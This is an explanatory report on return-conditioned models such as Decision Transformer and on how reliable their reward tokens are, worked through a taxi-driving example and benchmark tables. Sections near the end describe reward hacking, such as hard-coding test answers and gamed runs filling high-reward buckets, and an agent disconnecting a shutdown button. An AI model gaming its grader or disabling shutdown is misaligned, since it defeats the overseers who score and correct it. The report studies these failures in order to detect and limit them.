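# Return-conditioned sequence models and the reliability of reward tokens

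## What it means to condition a policy on reward

A return-conditioned model is a machine-learning model that learns to act from records of good and bad past attempts, each labeled with how well it went. After training, a user supplies the label of a good attempt, and the model produces the kind of actions that went with that label in the records. The label may be a number, such as a game score, or a discrete symbol that stands for "high reward" or "low reward". The method is appealing largely because it turns learning to act well into ordinary prediction, which language models already do at scale. Basic probability partly explains how far the label controls the quality of the actions.

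### The vocabulary, on a drive to the station

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. Suppose a taxi driver is taking a passenger to a railway station. At each junction the driver sees the traffic and the clock (the situation) and takes a turning (the action). A *policy* is any rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. The reward is −1 for every minute on the road. A *trajectory* is the full record of one drive, with observations, actions and rewards in order. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, so a 25-minute drive has a return of −25. The *return-to-go* is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end, so ten minutes into that drive it is −15. The *target return* is the return a user asks the model for, such as −20 for a 20-minute drive.

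The firm also has a log of last year's drives, recorded from some good drivers and some hopeless ones. The *behaviour policy* is the whole mixture of driving that produced the log. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to copy the logged actions, with no reward label, and yields something like the firm's average driver. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines *offline reinforcement learning* as learning the best policy possible from a static dataset, which here means using the log without sending out any new cars. Return conditioning is one way to attempt this. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes its training step as behaviour cloning with the return-to-go as an extra input.

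A *return-conditioned policy* chooses actions based on the situation and a stated return. If the return is stated as a discrete symbol, that symbol is called a *reward token*. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses two reward tokens to train language models that operate software tools. A trajectory gets the high-reward token if the agent left the system in the correct final state and made every essential call with the right parameters, and the low-reward token otherwise. In the taxi example, the equivalent reward would be 1 if the passenger catches the train and 0 if not. With this coarser reward, a few lines of arithmetic can show the central idea.

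### Conditioning reweights past behaviour

Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, training converges on the probability of each action in the log, given the situation and the return that followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) use Bayes' rule to factor that probability in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*:

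$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $g$ the requested return and $\beta$ the behaviour policy. The fraction divides the chance of getting return $g$ after action $a$ by the overall chance of getting it from that situation. Conditioning makes an action more likely than it was in the log if its fraction is above one, and less likely if it is below one. Both chances assume that, after the action, driving continues as it did in the log, including any later mistakes.

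At the last junction before the station, drivers can stay on the ring road (action A) or cut through a back street (action B). They choose A 80% of the time and catch the train on 10% of those drives. They choose B 20% of the time and catch it on 60%. In 1,000 logged drives, they catch the train 80 times by the ring road and 120 times by the back street, for an overall success rate of 20%. A model conditioned on success therefore picks B 120 / 200 = 60% of the time. The formula gives the same result, because B's share triples (0.6 / 0.2 = 3) and A's share halves (0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5). The conditioned model's success rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40.

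That doubles the old rate, but the log shows that always taking the back street would catch 60% of trains. The conditioned model still sends 40% of its cars round the ring road, because 40% of the successful drives went that way. It reproduces what drivers did on the days that went well, and nothing in its training compares the two routes and picks the better one.

The low label works the same way. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) gives the formula for conditioning on failure, which multiplies each action's old share by its failure rate divided by the overall failure rate. Of the 800 missed trains, 720 came after a trip on the ring road, so under the low label the model picks B 10% of the time.

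| Policy at the junction | Ring road (A) | Back street (B) | Trains caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy, or behaviour cloning | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Conditioned on success | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Conditioned on failure | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| Always the better action | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Conditioning on success improves a policy more when the choice of action made more difference to success in the logged data. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and relates the gain to a quantity called action-influence. This is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the available actions' success rates, with each action weighted by how often the behaviour policy chose it. Action-influence equals the relative improvement in success rate for a single decision, and is a lower bound on it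 for longer tasks. At the taxi junction, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.2, so action-influence is 1 and the success rate doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

Russo's own example is less encouraging. Two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better option. The guarantee holds, but the improvement can be negligible. Action-influence also drops to zero when every driver takes the same route, because conditioning multiplies each route's original share and a share of zero stays zero. If the drivers had used the back street on just 1% of drives, conditioning would have raised its share to about 6% and the success rate from 10.5% to about 13%. The result also assumes that the label marks the outcome the user cares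 about. If the label is defined by a cut-off on a numerical score, conditioning on it can favour gambles over dependable choices.

An obvious repair is to put the conditioned model on the road, log its drives, and condition on success again. In the taxi case, the second round brings the back street's share to 90% and the success rate to 55%, and a third brings the success rate to 59%. This works because every new drive was an attempt at success. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show what can go wrong when the new data come from several different requests. In their analysis, each round first pools the data, which averages the policies behind the different requests, and then conditions, which reweights that average. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can lower returns by more than the reweighting raises them. In their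 example, with one situation and two equally common tasks, the policies' returns ended about 13% lower than they started.

The taxi firm could have a milder version of this problem. If it ran a fifth of its cars under the high label and the rest under the low label, the back street's share in the pooled log would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. This matches the original log, so another round of conditioning would gain nothing.

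### Where the idea came from

Two groups published the idea independently in December 2019. Standard methods predict rewards, but Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, makes the reward an input instead. The input is a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience is then a correct example of obeying the command for the reward it produced. By Schmidhuber's count, a single run of 1,000 steps supplies roughly half a million such examples.

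Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) reported the companion experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a small enough world requires no neural network. One can look up every past segment that began in the present situation and had the requested length and total reward, then calculate the share that opened with each action, as with the 120 back-street drives out of 200 successes. Larger worlds call for a network because most requests match no past segment exactly. Srivastava and colleagues state that the method does not formally maximise expected return. They got high returns by training only on the best trajectories collected so far and, when gathering new data, asking for returns at or somewhat above the average of the best.

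Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm by starting from imitation learning, which normally needs expert demonstrations. A mediocre trajectory is a poor example of how to do the task but a good example of how to get a mediocre return, so with the right label it becomes usable training data. They tried labeling trajectories with the return itself and with the *advantage* (how much better an action is expected to turn out than the policy's average from the same situation). The advantage worked better, but still fell well short of the strongest reinforcement learning methods of the time. They also multiplied the requested value into each layer of the network, rather than just appending it to the input, so that the network could not ignore the value.

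Both projects gathered new experience during training. In 2021, researchers applied the idea to fixed datasets, using transformers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style model on sequences of returns-to-go, states and actions, and used the target return much like a prompt. The Trajectory Transformer, from the same year, is often mentioned alongside it but works differently. As Murphy describes it, the model learns to predict states, actions and rewards jointly, and a search procedure then selects continuations with high reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude it from the return-conditioned family because the search is a form of planning.

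### Four things "reliable control" can mean

People who say that a reward label controls a model may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

The most modest claim is that **the high label improves behaviour**, and even this needs a baseline. The taxi model catches 40% of trains under the high label, against 20% for behaviour cloning and 15% under the low label. The *high-low gap*, the success rate under the high-reward token minus the rate under the low-reward token, is therefore 25 percentage points. The gap alone can mislead, because a model that scored 20% under the high label and 15% under the low one would have a gap of five points but do no better than a model trained without labels.

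**Ordering** means that a higher request leads to a higher average return. With two tokens, this is a positive high-low gap, but with numerical targets it must hold across the whole range of requests. Chen and colleagues report that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated in their tests. A method can also sacrifice reliability in part of the range to perform better at the top. Srivastava and colleagues warn that their agent may not reliably follow requests for low returns because they kept only the best trajectories.

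**Calibration** means that the average return achieved equals the return requested. This is stricter than correct ordering, since a model that returned 10, 20 and 30 for requests of 20, 40 and 60 would order them correctly but miss every target. Calibration matters whenever the user wants something other than the maximum. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) give the example of computer opponents in a video game, which should play badly against beginners and well against experts. They find that the Decision Transformer often misses its target by a wide margin. Such errors are more serious when the request is a limit on harm. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a variant that takes a target for safety cost as well as one for reward. Some of the variant's trained policies exceeded the permitted cost and others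 stayed needlessly far below it, depending on the task and the model.

A model can be miscalibrated even if it was trained well. The taxi model in the table reproduces the log's conditional probabilities exactly, yet requesting a return of 1 yields an average return of 0.40, and requesting 0 yields 0.15. The route only changes the probability of catching the train, so no route can guarantee a return of 1 or 0.

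The last claim is that **control persists under new conditions and after further training**. The identity describes situations and returns that occur in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what the policy does when the target is far above anything in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a target set too low may lead the model to imitate mediocre trajectories.

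Further training can weaken the distinction between the two reward tokens. After teaching their model the tokens, Zhong and colleagues train it again with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. The score depends on whether the attempt succeeded, whichever token the model was given. GRPO therefore reinforces success under the low-reward token as much as success under the high-reward token, contrary to what the low token meant in the first stage. A penalty for drifting from the first-stage model counteracts this effect. Only testing the finished model under both tokens can show which influence is stronger.

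## Scoring and labelling the training data

A reward token gets its meaning from the training examples labelled with it. If a builder labels the wrong trajectories as high-reward, the model learns the wrong meaning, and a larger model or a longer training run will not correct it. The builder has to decide what to measure in each trajectory, how precisely to record the score and where to place it, and then check how often the score is wrong.

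### Five labels for the same five drives

The table shows five drives from the taxi firm's log, all to the station. The second column gives the length of each drive and, in brackets, the firm's average for the same pickup point and traffic. The remaining columns show labels a builder could attach to each drive. The buckets divide the whole log into quarters, from fastest (1) to slowest (4), with cut-offs at 20, 25 and 35 minutes.

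| Drive | Minutes (average) | Return | Bucket | Train | Speed / safety, out of 5 | Advantage sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (10) | −12 | 1 | caught | 5 / 4 | − |
| 2 | 19 (25) | −19 | 1 | caught | 4 / 1 | + |
| 3 | 21 (20) | −21 | 2 | caught | 4 / 5 | − |
| 4 | 26 (33) | −26 | 3 | missed | 3 / 5 | + |
| 5 | 40 (30) | −40 | 4 | missed | 1 / 3 | − |

The **numeric return** distinguishes all five drives, and the builder can restate it as a return-to-go at any point. It leaves out whatever the reward leaves out, such as the red lights that the second driver ran. It also leaves few examples of each value. Few drives from a given pickup point take exactly 21 minutes, so the model has to generalize from drives of similar length. Language models add a practical difficulty because they read a number as pieces of text. *[Preprint] Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*,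 an online discussion of work on good and bad tokens, mentions that numerical rewards need some care with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into those pieces.

**Quantile buckets** group similar returns, so each label has plenty of examples. Quark, a training method for language models, uses them. However, the boundaries between buckets are arbitrary. Drives 1 and 2 share a bucket although they are seven minutes apart, while drives 2 and 3 are two minutes apart and fall into different buckets. The buckets also depend on which drives are in the log, so a drive in the top quarter at this firm might be below average at a better one.

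The **binary success token** records only whether the passenger caught the train. That may be all the user cares about, but it hides near misses and can magnify small grading errors. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models for competitive programming, reports an error rate of 5.27% for its individual test labels. Its reward is the fraction of tests passed, so one bad test changes the score only slightly. An all-or-nothing label would be far more sensitive to the same errors. With 20 tests and independent errors at that rate, a correct program would pass about 95% of the tests on average but all 20 only 34% of the time.

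**Attribute scores**, which the SteerLM method uses for language models, keep the second driver's recklessness visible. A user can ask for speed 4 and safety 5, and drive 3 is an example of that combination. But every attribute needs its own scorer, and five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 possible requests, most of which a modest dataset won't contain.

The **advantage sign**, which some robot-learning work uses, is the only label here that marks drive 4 as good and drive 1 as bad. Drive 4 was seven minutes faster than average for a hard trip, and drive 1 was two minutes slower than average for an easy one. Strictly, an advantage belongs to a single action, but the table roughly estimates one sign for each whole drive from its return minus the average for that trip. The sign leaves out the size of the difference, so drives 3 and 5 look equally bad, and users can't use it to ask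 for a 20-minute drive.

With the other labels, the model can still account for some differences in difficulty, because its input includes the situation as well as the label. If that input covers the pickup point and the traffic, the model can compare easy trips with other easy trips. But coarse labels may not distinguish between actions in the same situation. If every drive from a nearby pickup point lands in bucket 1, each action there has the same chance of earning that label, so asking for bucket 1 doesn't change how likely the model is to choose each action.

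### Where the label goes, and how many examples carry it

Decision Transformer puts a return-to-go before every action, so each label describes the reward still to come. A single label in the prompt is simpler, and it suits a success token because the whole run has one outcome. In a long run, though, that label is far from the later actions, and it does not change as the run goes well or badly.

Repeating the reward token at every turn keeps it close to the text it conditions, but it also marks every turn of a successful run as high, including a mistake that the agent later repaired. Scoring each turn separately avoids this but requires a scorer that can judge a turn on its own. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled at an even finer scale, putting a good or bad token before each sentence when they trained language models from scratch.

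What a token means also depends on the cut-off used to assign it. In *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, a forum post about the research, the team explains that they gave the good token to only about the safest 5% of sentences. The rest got the bad token, so most of the "bad" text was presumably harmless. Given the bad token, the model tended to produce toxic text, but not every time. With a cut-off that strict, the bad token describes something close to ordinary data, and comparing the two tokens compares the best text with the average more than with the worst.

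Changing the proportion of successes without moving the cut-off has a limited effect. In the taxi log, 200 of 1,000 drives caught the train, and 120 of those took the back street. If the firm repeated each successful drive until it appeared four times, half the log would be successes, but the back street's share of them would still be 60% (480 out of 800). The repetition gives a network more training on the high token but no new examples. Deleting the failures would also leave the share at 60%. Every example would then have the same token, so the token would carry no information, and the model would lose 800 drives it could have learned from about roads and traffic.

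### When "high" comes to mean "from the better source"

Good and bad examples often come from different sources. Suppose a developer collects 500 runs from a strong model, which succeeds 80% of the time, and 500 from a weak one, which succeeds 10% of the time. The strong model also opens every run with a numbered plan, which doesn't affect whether it succeeds. Labeling each run high or low by outcome puts 450 runs in the high group, 400 of them from the strong model. The plan therefore appears in 89% of high runs but only 18% of low ones, and a model trained on these labels can fit much of the data by learning that "high" means "write like the strong model".

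The success rate can be much higher under the high token than under the low token even if the model has learned nothing about what separates a good run from a bad run by the same source. If the model learned only to associate the tokens with sources, and could copy each source's skill along with its style, it would succeed on 72% of tasks under the high token and 23% under the low token. If it could copy the style but not the skill, the high token would produce numbered plans followed by ordinary failures. Labeling by source instead of outcome would be worse, since the strong model's 100 failures would then carry the high token too.

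*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar ambiguity in models fine-tuned on a reward for helpfulness. Such a model might learn to predict a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, and both fit the rewards equally well.

To check whether the token tracks quality or source, a builder can keep some of the strong model's failures and the weak model's successes out of training, label them by outcome, and measure the probability the trained model assigns them under each token. If the token tracks quality, the weak model's successes should be more probable under "high" than under "low", and the strong model's failures less probable. If it tracks the source, the pattern reverses. In this example, a token that meant only the source would make the strong model's failures about five times as probable under "high" as under "low", and the weak model's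 successes about one-seventh as probable.

The check can use existing runs if they include failures by the strong model and successes by the weak one. If the strong model never fails and the weak one never succeeds, the builder cannot separate quality from source, and has to collect runs of the strong model on harder tasks and the weak model on easier ones. A builder who has both kinds of run can also add a separate token for the source, then hold it fixed while switching the reward token.

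### How a few wrong scores fill the high bucket

So far this report has treated outcomes as correct, but in practice a score comes from a test program, a human rater or another model, and each makes mistakes. *TOPReward* (2026), for example, scores videos of robots by asking a vision-language model whether the robot completed the instruction and using the probability of the answer "True" as the score. That probability helps to separate successes from failures, but wrapping the question in a chat format can make the scores for the same videos substantially worse.

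Some scoring errors are worse than random ones. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a coding agent prints the expected output instead of computing it. Suppose a builder has 1,000 runs of such an agent, and the grader gives high scores to 90% of real successes, all gamed runs and 2% of failures.

| Kind of run | Runs | Scored high | Share of all runs | Share of high bucket |
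|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 100 | 90 | 10% | 71% |
| Gamed | 20 | 20 | 2% | 16% |
| Failure | 880 | 17.6 | 88% | 14% |

This grader scores 95% of the runs correctly, but nearly 30% of the runs in its high bucket don't belong there. Gamed runs are 7.8 times as common in that bucket as among all runs, while real successes are 7.1 times as common, because the grader scores every gamed run high but misses some real successes.

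A model that reproduced the high bucket would truly succeed on 71% of its runs, while the same grader would score about 79% of them high. If the builder then trained on the model's own runs and conditioned on the high label again, with the same error rates, true success would peak at about 80% in the second round and then decline. Failures would disappear quickly, and after that each round would mostly replace real successes with gamed runs. By the sixteenth round, gamed runs would outnumber real successes.

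All this depends on gamed runs passing the grader. In a manual check of 700 runs of its trained model, *X-Coder* found signs of hacking in 60, mostly hard-coded answers to the sample cases in the problem statement. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution. Signs of hacking therefore appeared in 8.6% of all runs but only 0.18% of passing runs. A high label based on those hidden tests would have excluded nearly all of the hacked runs.

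*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer, but the grader checks only the last pair. An answer that gets just that pair right earns the same reward as a correct one. A reward token based on this grader would be identical for both, so no amount of training on the token could separate them. In the experiment, only audits against the true answers can tell them apart. The builder of a reward token can reduce the auditing work by concentrating on the high-scoring bucket. In the 1,000-run example, checking 50 of the 128 or so high-scoring runs would turn up about eight gamed ones.

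When the scorer is a trained model, the quality of its training data also matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which a learned scorer picks the best of many sampled answers and a more trusted model supplies the "true" score. Reward hacking was more evident when the scorer had been trained on noisy labels or on less data. Return conditioning is a different procedure, but it also favours whatever the scorer overrates.

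### Experiments with corrupted rewards

Random errors do less harm. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Decision Transformer and several other methods on nine simulated robot tasks after corrupting 30% of the recorded rewards. In one version they replaced those rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, and in the other they flipped the rewards' signs. Most of the datasets were small, with 19 to 204 trajectories.

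Decision Transformer averaged 50.9 with random rewards and 54.7 with the rewards' signs flipped, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Behaviour cloning, which doesn't use rewards, scored 38.9 both times. Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, scored below 5. But the ranking depended on the amount of data. With the full datasets for three walking and running tasks, a value-based method designed for corrupted data averaged 60.4 under random rewards, against 52.3 for Decision Transformer.

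Randomly flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards in a long trajectory shrinks its return to about 40% of its true size (0.7 − 0.3). Good and bad trajectories shrink by about the same proportion, so their order mostly stays the same, which helps to explain why training could tolerate the flipped signs.

A model may also tolerate errors in its return labels because it makes little use of them. Decision Transformer's lead over behaviour cloning cannot all come from the return label, because it also receives the previous 20 steps as input, while the behaviour-cloning model receives only the present one. When Xu and colleagues removed the returns from the input, they found that results on the kitchen tasks depended less on them than results on the walking and running tasks. Robustness of this kind does not help a user who wants to control the model through the label.

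Their improved version, Robust Decision Transformer, raised the averages to 63.5 and 61.5. It randomly drops parts of its internal representation during training, gives less weight to examples it predicts badly, and learns to predict rewards so it can replace recorded ones that look like outliers. These methods suit scattered errors, but they would probably miss a gamed run, because the grader rewards the same trick every time, which makes the false reward easy to predict.

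### Whether asking for a high score asks for gaming

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a user can condition a predictive model only on observations, never directly on facts. In their example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If the model predicts that the camera will show the diamond, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and put a picture in front of the lens. Training labels are observations too, and someone can fake them or get them wrong. A "high" token therefore means only that the grader scored the run high. Hubinger and colleagues extend the point to rewards: a model trained on human ratings of beauty might learn about beauty itself, about one rater's taste, or about a flatterer who wants that rater's approval.

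Sam Marks is more hopeful in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. He argues that if the people who produced the training data rarely gamed the score, a model that imitates the high scorers among them will rarely game it either. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* makes the same argument about a game in which the player can disconnect a shutdown button. Disconnecting the button raises the expected score, and an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would learn this. But if even the winners in the data seldom disconnected it, a model conditioned on winning will seldom do so either.

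Marks sees the danger starting when the model trains on its own runs, because gamed runs can then accumulate until they look normal. He imagines 10,000 stored runs, one of them gamed, and a request for a score in the top 5%. Only one of the 500 runs that match the request is gamed, so a model that always gamed would predict the other 499 very badly. He expects any shift to be gradual, which would give people time to step in. He suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human runs.

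A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* disagreed, arguing that a single gamed run might be enough because a capable model learns how its environment works. If the model saw many scores near 100 and then one of 10,000, it would revise its idea of what a top score is. Marks replied that in the design he had in mind, the software calculates the target from the stored runs rather than from the model's beliefs about top scores.

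That answers the objection for a broad request. The gamed run is one example in 500 under a top-5% label, but it is the only example when the label is numeric and the request is for 10,000. The commenter also raised a harder case, a hack that lets the agent choose its final score. Conditioning favours whatever produces the requested score most reliably, and such a hack would hit a moderate target more reliably than honest play.

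It is safer to ask for a score that honest runs often reach. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* argues that conditioning on such a score exploits human raters less than maximizing their ratings does, though it still exploits them somewhat, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. Hubinger and colleagues likewise see an advantage in Decision Transformer letting users specify an exact level of reward. But they add that users can easily ask by accident for far more reward than the model has ever seen, so careless use could make the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

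## Training and running a Decision Transformer

Once the trajectories are labelled, the next steps are to train a model on them and then run it. These steps are easiest to follow in Decision Transformer, the GPT-style model from Chen and colleagues.

### From a logged drive to a training example

Suppose a drive in the taxi firm's log had four legs, which took 6, 4, 8 and 5 minutes. Its return is −23, and the returns-to-go at the start of each leg are −23, −17, −13 and −5. The model receives the drive as one interleaved sequence. Each leg contributes its return-to-go, then the situation at the junction (called the state, $s$), then the action ($a$):

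$$-23,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ -17,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ -13,\ s_3,\ a_3,\ -5,\ s_4,\ a_4$$

A transformer works on vectors of equal length, called embeddings. Separate learned linear layers convert returns, states and actions into embeddings, with a small convolutional network replacing the state layer when the state is an image. The model then adds a learned vector for the time step to each embedding. The return, state and action from the same time step all get the same vector, whereas a language model numbers every token separately.

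The model's input covers only the last $K$ steps, which makes $3K$ entries. Chen and colleagues used a $K$ of 20 for simulated walking robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. A causal mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones, so the output at $s_3$ depends on everything up to and including $s_3$, but not on $a_3$. Training compares that output with the recorded $a_3$. For a choice among discrete actions, the loss is the average over the window of

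$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t)$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go at step $t$. For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Chen and colleagues also tried making the model predict states and returns, and found no improvement.

A low loss does not guarantee high returns. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained simpler models of the same family on a simulated kitchen robot. Models with different network sizes and settings had nearly identical losses on held-out data, but their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

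### Running the model

At run time nobody knows the return yet, so the user supplies one. The model picks an action, the environment gives back a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

It then appends the new entries to the sequence, drops anything older than $K$ steps, and repeats. Here is a run of the taxi model with a target of −20:

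| Leg | Return-to-go requested | Minutes taken | Request after the leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 5 | −15 |
| 2 | −15 | 7 | −8 |
| 3 | −8 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | −4 | 6 | +2 |

The drive took 22 minutes, and the leftover +2 is the shortfall in minutes. Traffic on the second leg used up time, so the loop set a faster target for the rest of the drive. By the fourth leg, the target was to finish in four minutes. If no logged driver had finished from that junction in under five, the training data had no example for the model to imitate. Even a sensible initial target can therefore lead to later targets that no drive in the data met.

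With a success token, the loop has almost no effect. If the only reward is 1 for catching the train, no reward arrives until the end, so the request stays at 1 on every leg.

### The 2021 scores and what became of them

Chen and colleagues tested the model on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded trajectories. Nine of its datasets come from three simulated robots that run, hop or walk. Each robot has a "medium" dataset from a mediocre policy, a "medium-replay" dataset of everything recorded while that policy was learning, and a "medium-expert" dataset that mixes mediocre and expert runs. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the strongest value-based method in the comparison, averaged 63.9.

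Decision Transformer was also trained on four Atari games, using 1% of a large archive, or 500,000 steps per game. In the table below, 100 is the score of a professional gamer, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. The last two columns show results for the same architecture, first without the return, then with the return but only the latest step of context.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, no return | Return, one step of context |
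|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 73.9 ± 10 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 13.6 ± 11.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |

On Breakout, the spread across three runs is more than a third of Decision Transformer's score, so the size of its lead over CQL is very uncertain. On Qbert, CQL scored far higher.

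Decision Transformer lost its lead over CQL on the walking robots when Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a corrected version of the datasets. CQL averaged 80.6, well above Decision Transformer's 74.7. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper, and Emmons and colleagues point out that those scores used an older version of the datasets, with faults that the benchmark's maintainers later fixed. Most of CQL's gain came from two medium-replay datasets, where it rose from 48.6 to 97.8 on Hopper and from 26.7 to 86.1 on Walker.

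Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, also found CQL ahead on the original rewards. They then moved each trajectory's whole reward to its final step. CQL's average fell by half, while Decision Transformer's barely changed. In the taxi log, this change would turn the returns-to-go −23, −17, −13, −5 into −23 at all four steps, so the model would still receive the drive's total return at the first leg. CQL learns the value of an early action by passing information back one step at a time, so a reward at the final step has to pass back through all the steps in between.

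By 2026, the plain Decision Transformer is used mainly as a baseline. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists its score on the nine datasets as 76.2, again below CQL's.

| Comparison on the nine datasets | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Emmons and colleagues | 74.7 | 80.6 | 51.8 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, original rewards | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
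| Bhargava and colleagues, reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 76.2 | 80.6 | 52.6 |

Even for behaviour cloning, the average ranges from 38.7 to 52.6 depending on who ran it, so gaps of a few points between methods probably mean little.

Wang and colleagues object to the original design because the return, a single number, takes up as much of the sequence as the entire state. Their version, SlimDT, feeds the return in separately and shortens the sequence by a third. It averages 82.6 on the nine datasets. On six harder tasks with a simulated hand, it averages 53.1, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer and 15.6 for CQL. However, the 53.1 average is based on the best of eight wiring variants for each task, and the best single variant averages 48.3.

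The models with the highest recent scores add a value estimate or replace the return. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni et al., October 2026) reports average scores on the same nine datasets of 86.7 for QT, a descendant of Decision Transformer whose training also uses learned action values, and 87.8 for its own model. That model uses no return labels in its first stage of training and conditions each action on a prediction of the future.

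Ni and colleagues also tested models on reward functions not used in the first stage of training. Return conditioning averaged 66.6 and their full method 87.3. Part of that gap comes from a value estimate that guides fine-tuning, since their method averaged 80.4 without it. They argue that a return is an ambiguous description of the future. A 20-minute drive by the ring road and a 20-minute drive by the back street get the same label, and that label no longer measures what the firm rewards if it switches to rewarding low fuel use.

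### Whether the label beats copying the best trajectories

A much simpler way to use the scores is to clone only the best trajectories. Ideally, this gives the same result as conditioning on a success token, which at the taxi junction means taking the back street 60% of the time. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) make this argument in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, saying that when the reward comes only at the end, the return only identifies which trajectories were good.

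Experiments on robots mostly support this. On eight datasets, Chen and colleagues reported average scores of 56.7 for cloning the top 10% and 56.1 for Decision Transformer, although the eight scores they list for Decision Transformer average 54.9. Cloning everything averaged 39.5. In another of their tests, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later, and the training data came from random actions. With 10,000 trajectories, the success rate was 94.6% for Decision Transformer, 95.1% for cloning only the successes, and 1.6% for cloning everything.

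Omori and colleagues repeated the comparison on the nine walking datasets with the reward moved to the end. Cloning the top 10% averaged 78.2 and Decision Transformer averaged 75.4. Cloning scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, though some of the differences were tiny and several scores varied by ten points or more between runs. On two robot-arm tasks the success rates were 89% and 86%. The cloning network had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

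On Atari, by contrast, cloning the top 10% scored well below Decision Transformer, with 28.5 against 267.5 on Breakout, 2.5 against 106.1 on Pong and 1.1 against 2.5 on Seaquest. But the top tenth of 500,000 steps is only 50,000 steps, too few for a network that has to learn from screen images, so the gap reflects the discarded data as much as the benefit of the label. The cloning column in the Atari table is a fairer test of the label, because there the same transformer was trained on all the data without returns. Against that baseline, Decision Transformer's lead shrinks to 106.1 against 85.2 on Pong and 2.5 against 2.1 on Seaquest, and it is slightly behind on Qbert. It scored nearly twice as much only on Breakout, the game with the widest spread.

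Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, provide better evidence that the label can help. They trained a single model on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion recorded steps from players at every stage of learning. It beat a cloning model of the same design on 31 of the 41 games. In a test with smaller models, a Decision Transformer trained on all the data also beat both a cloning model and a Decision Transformer trained on only the top 10%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from poor play how the games work and what bad decisions lead to. They did only one training run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

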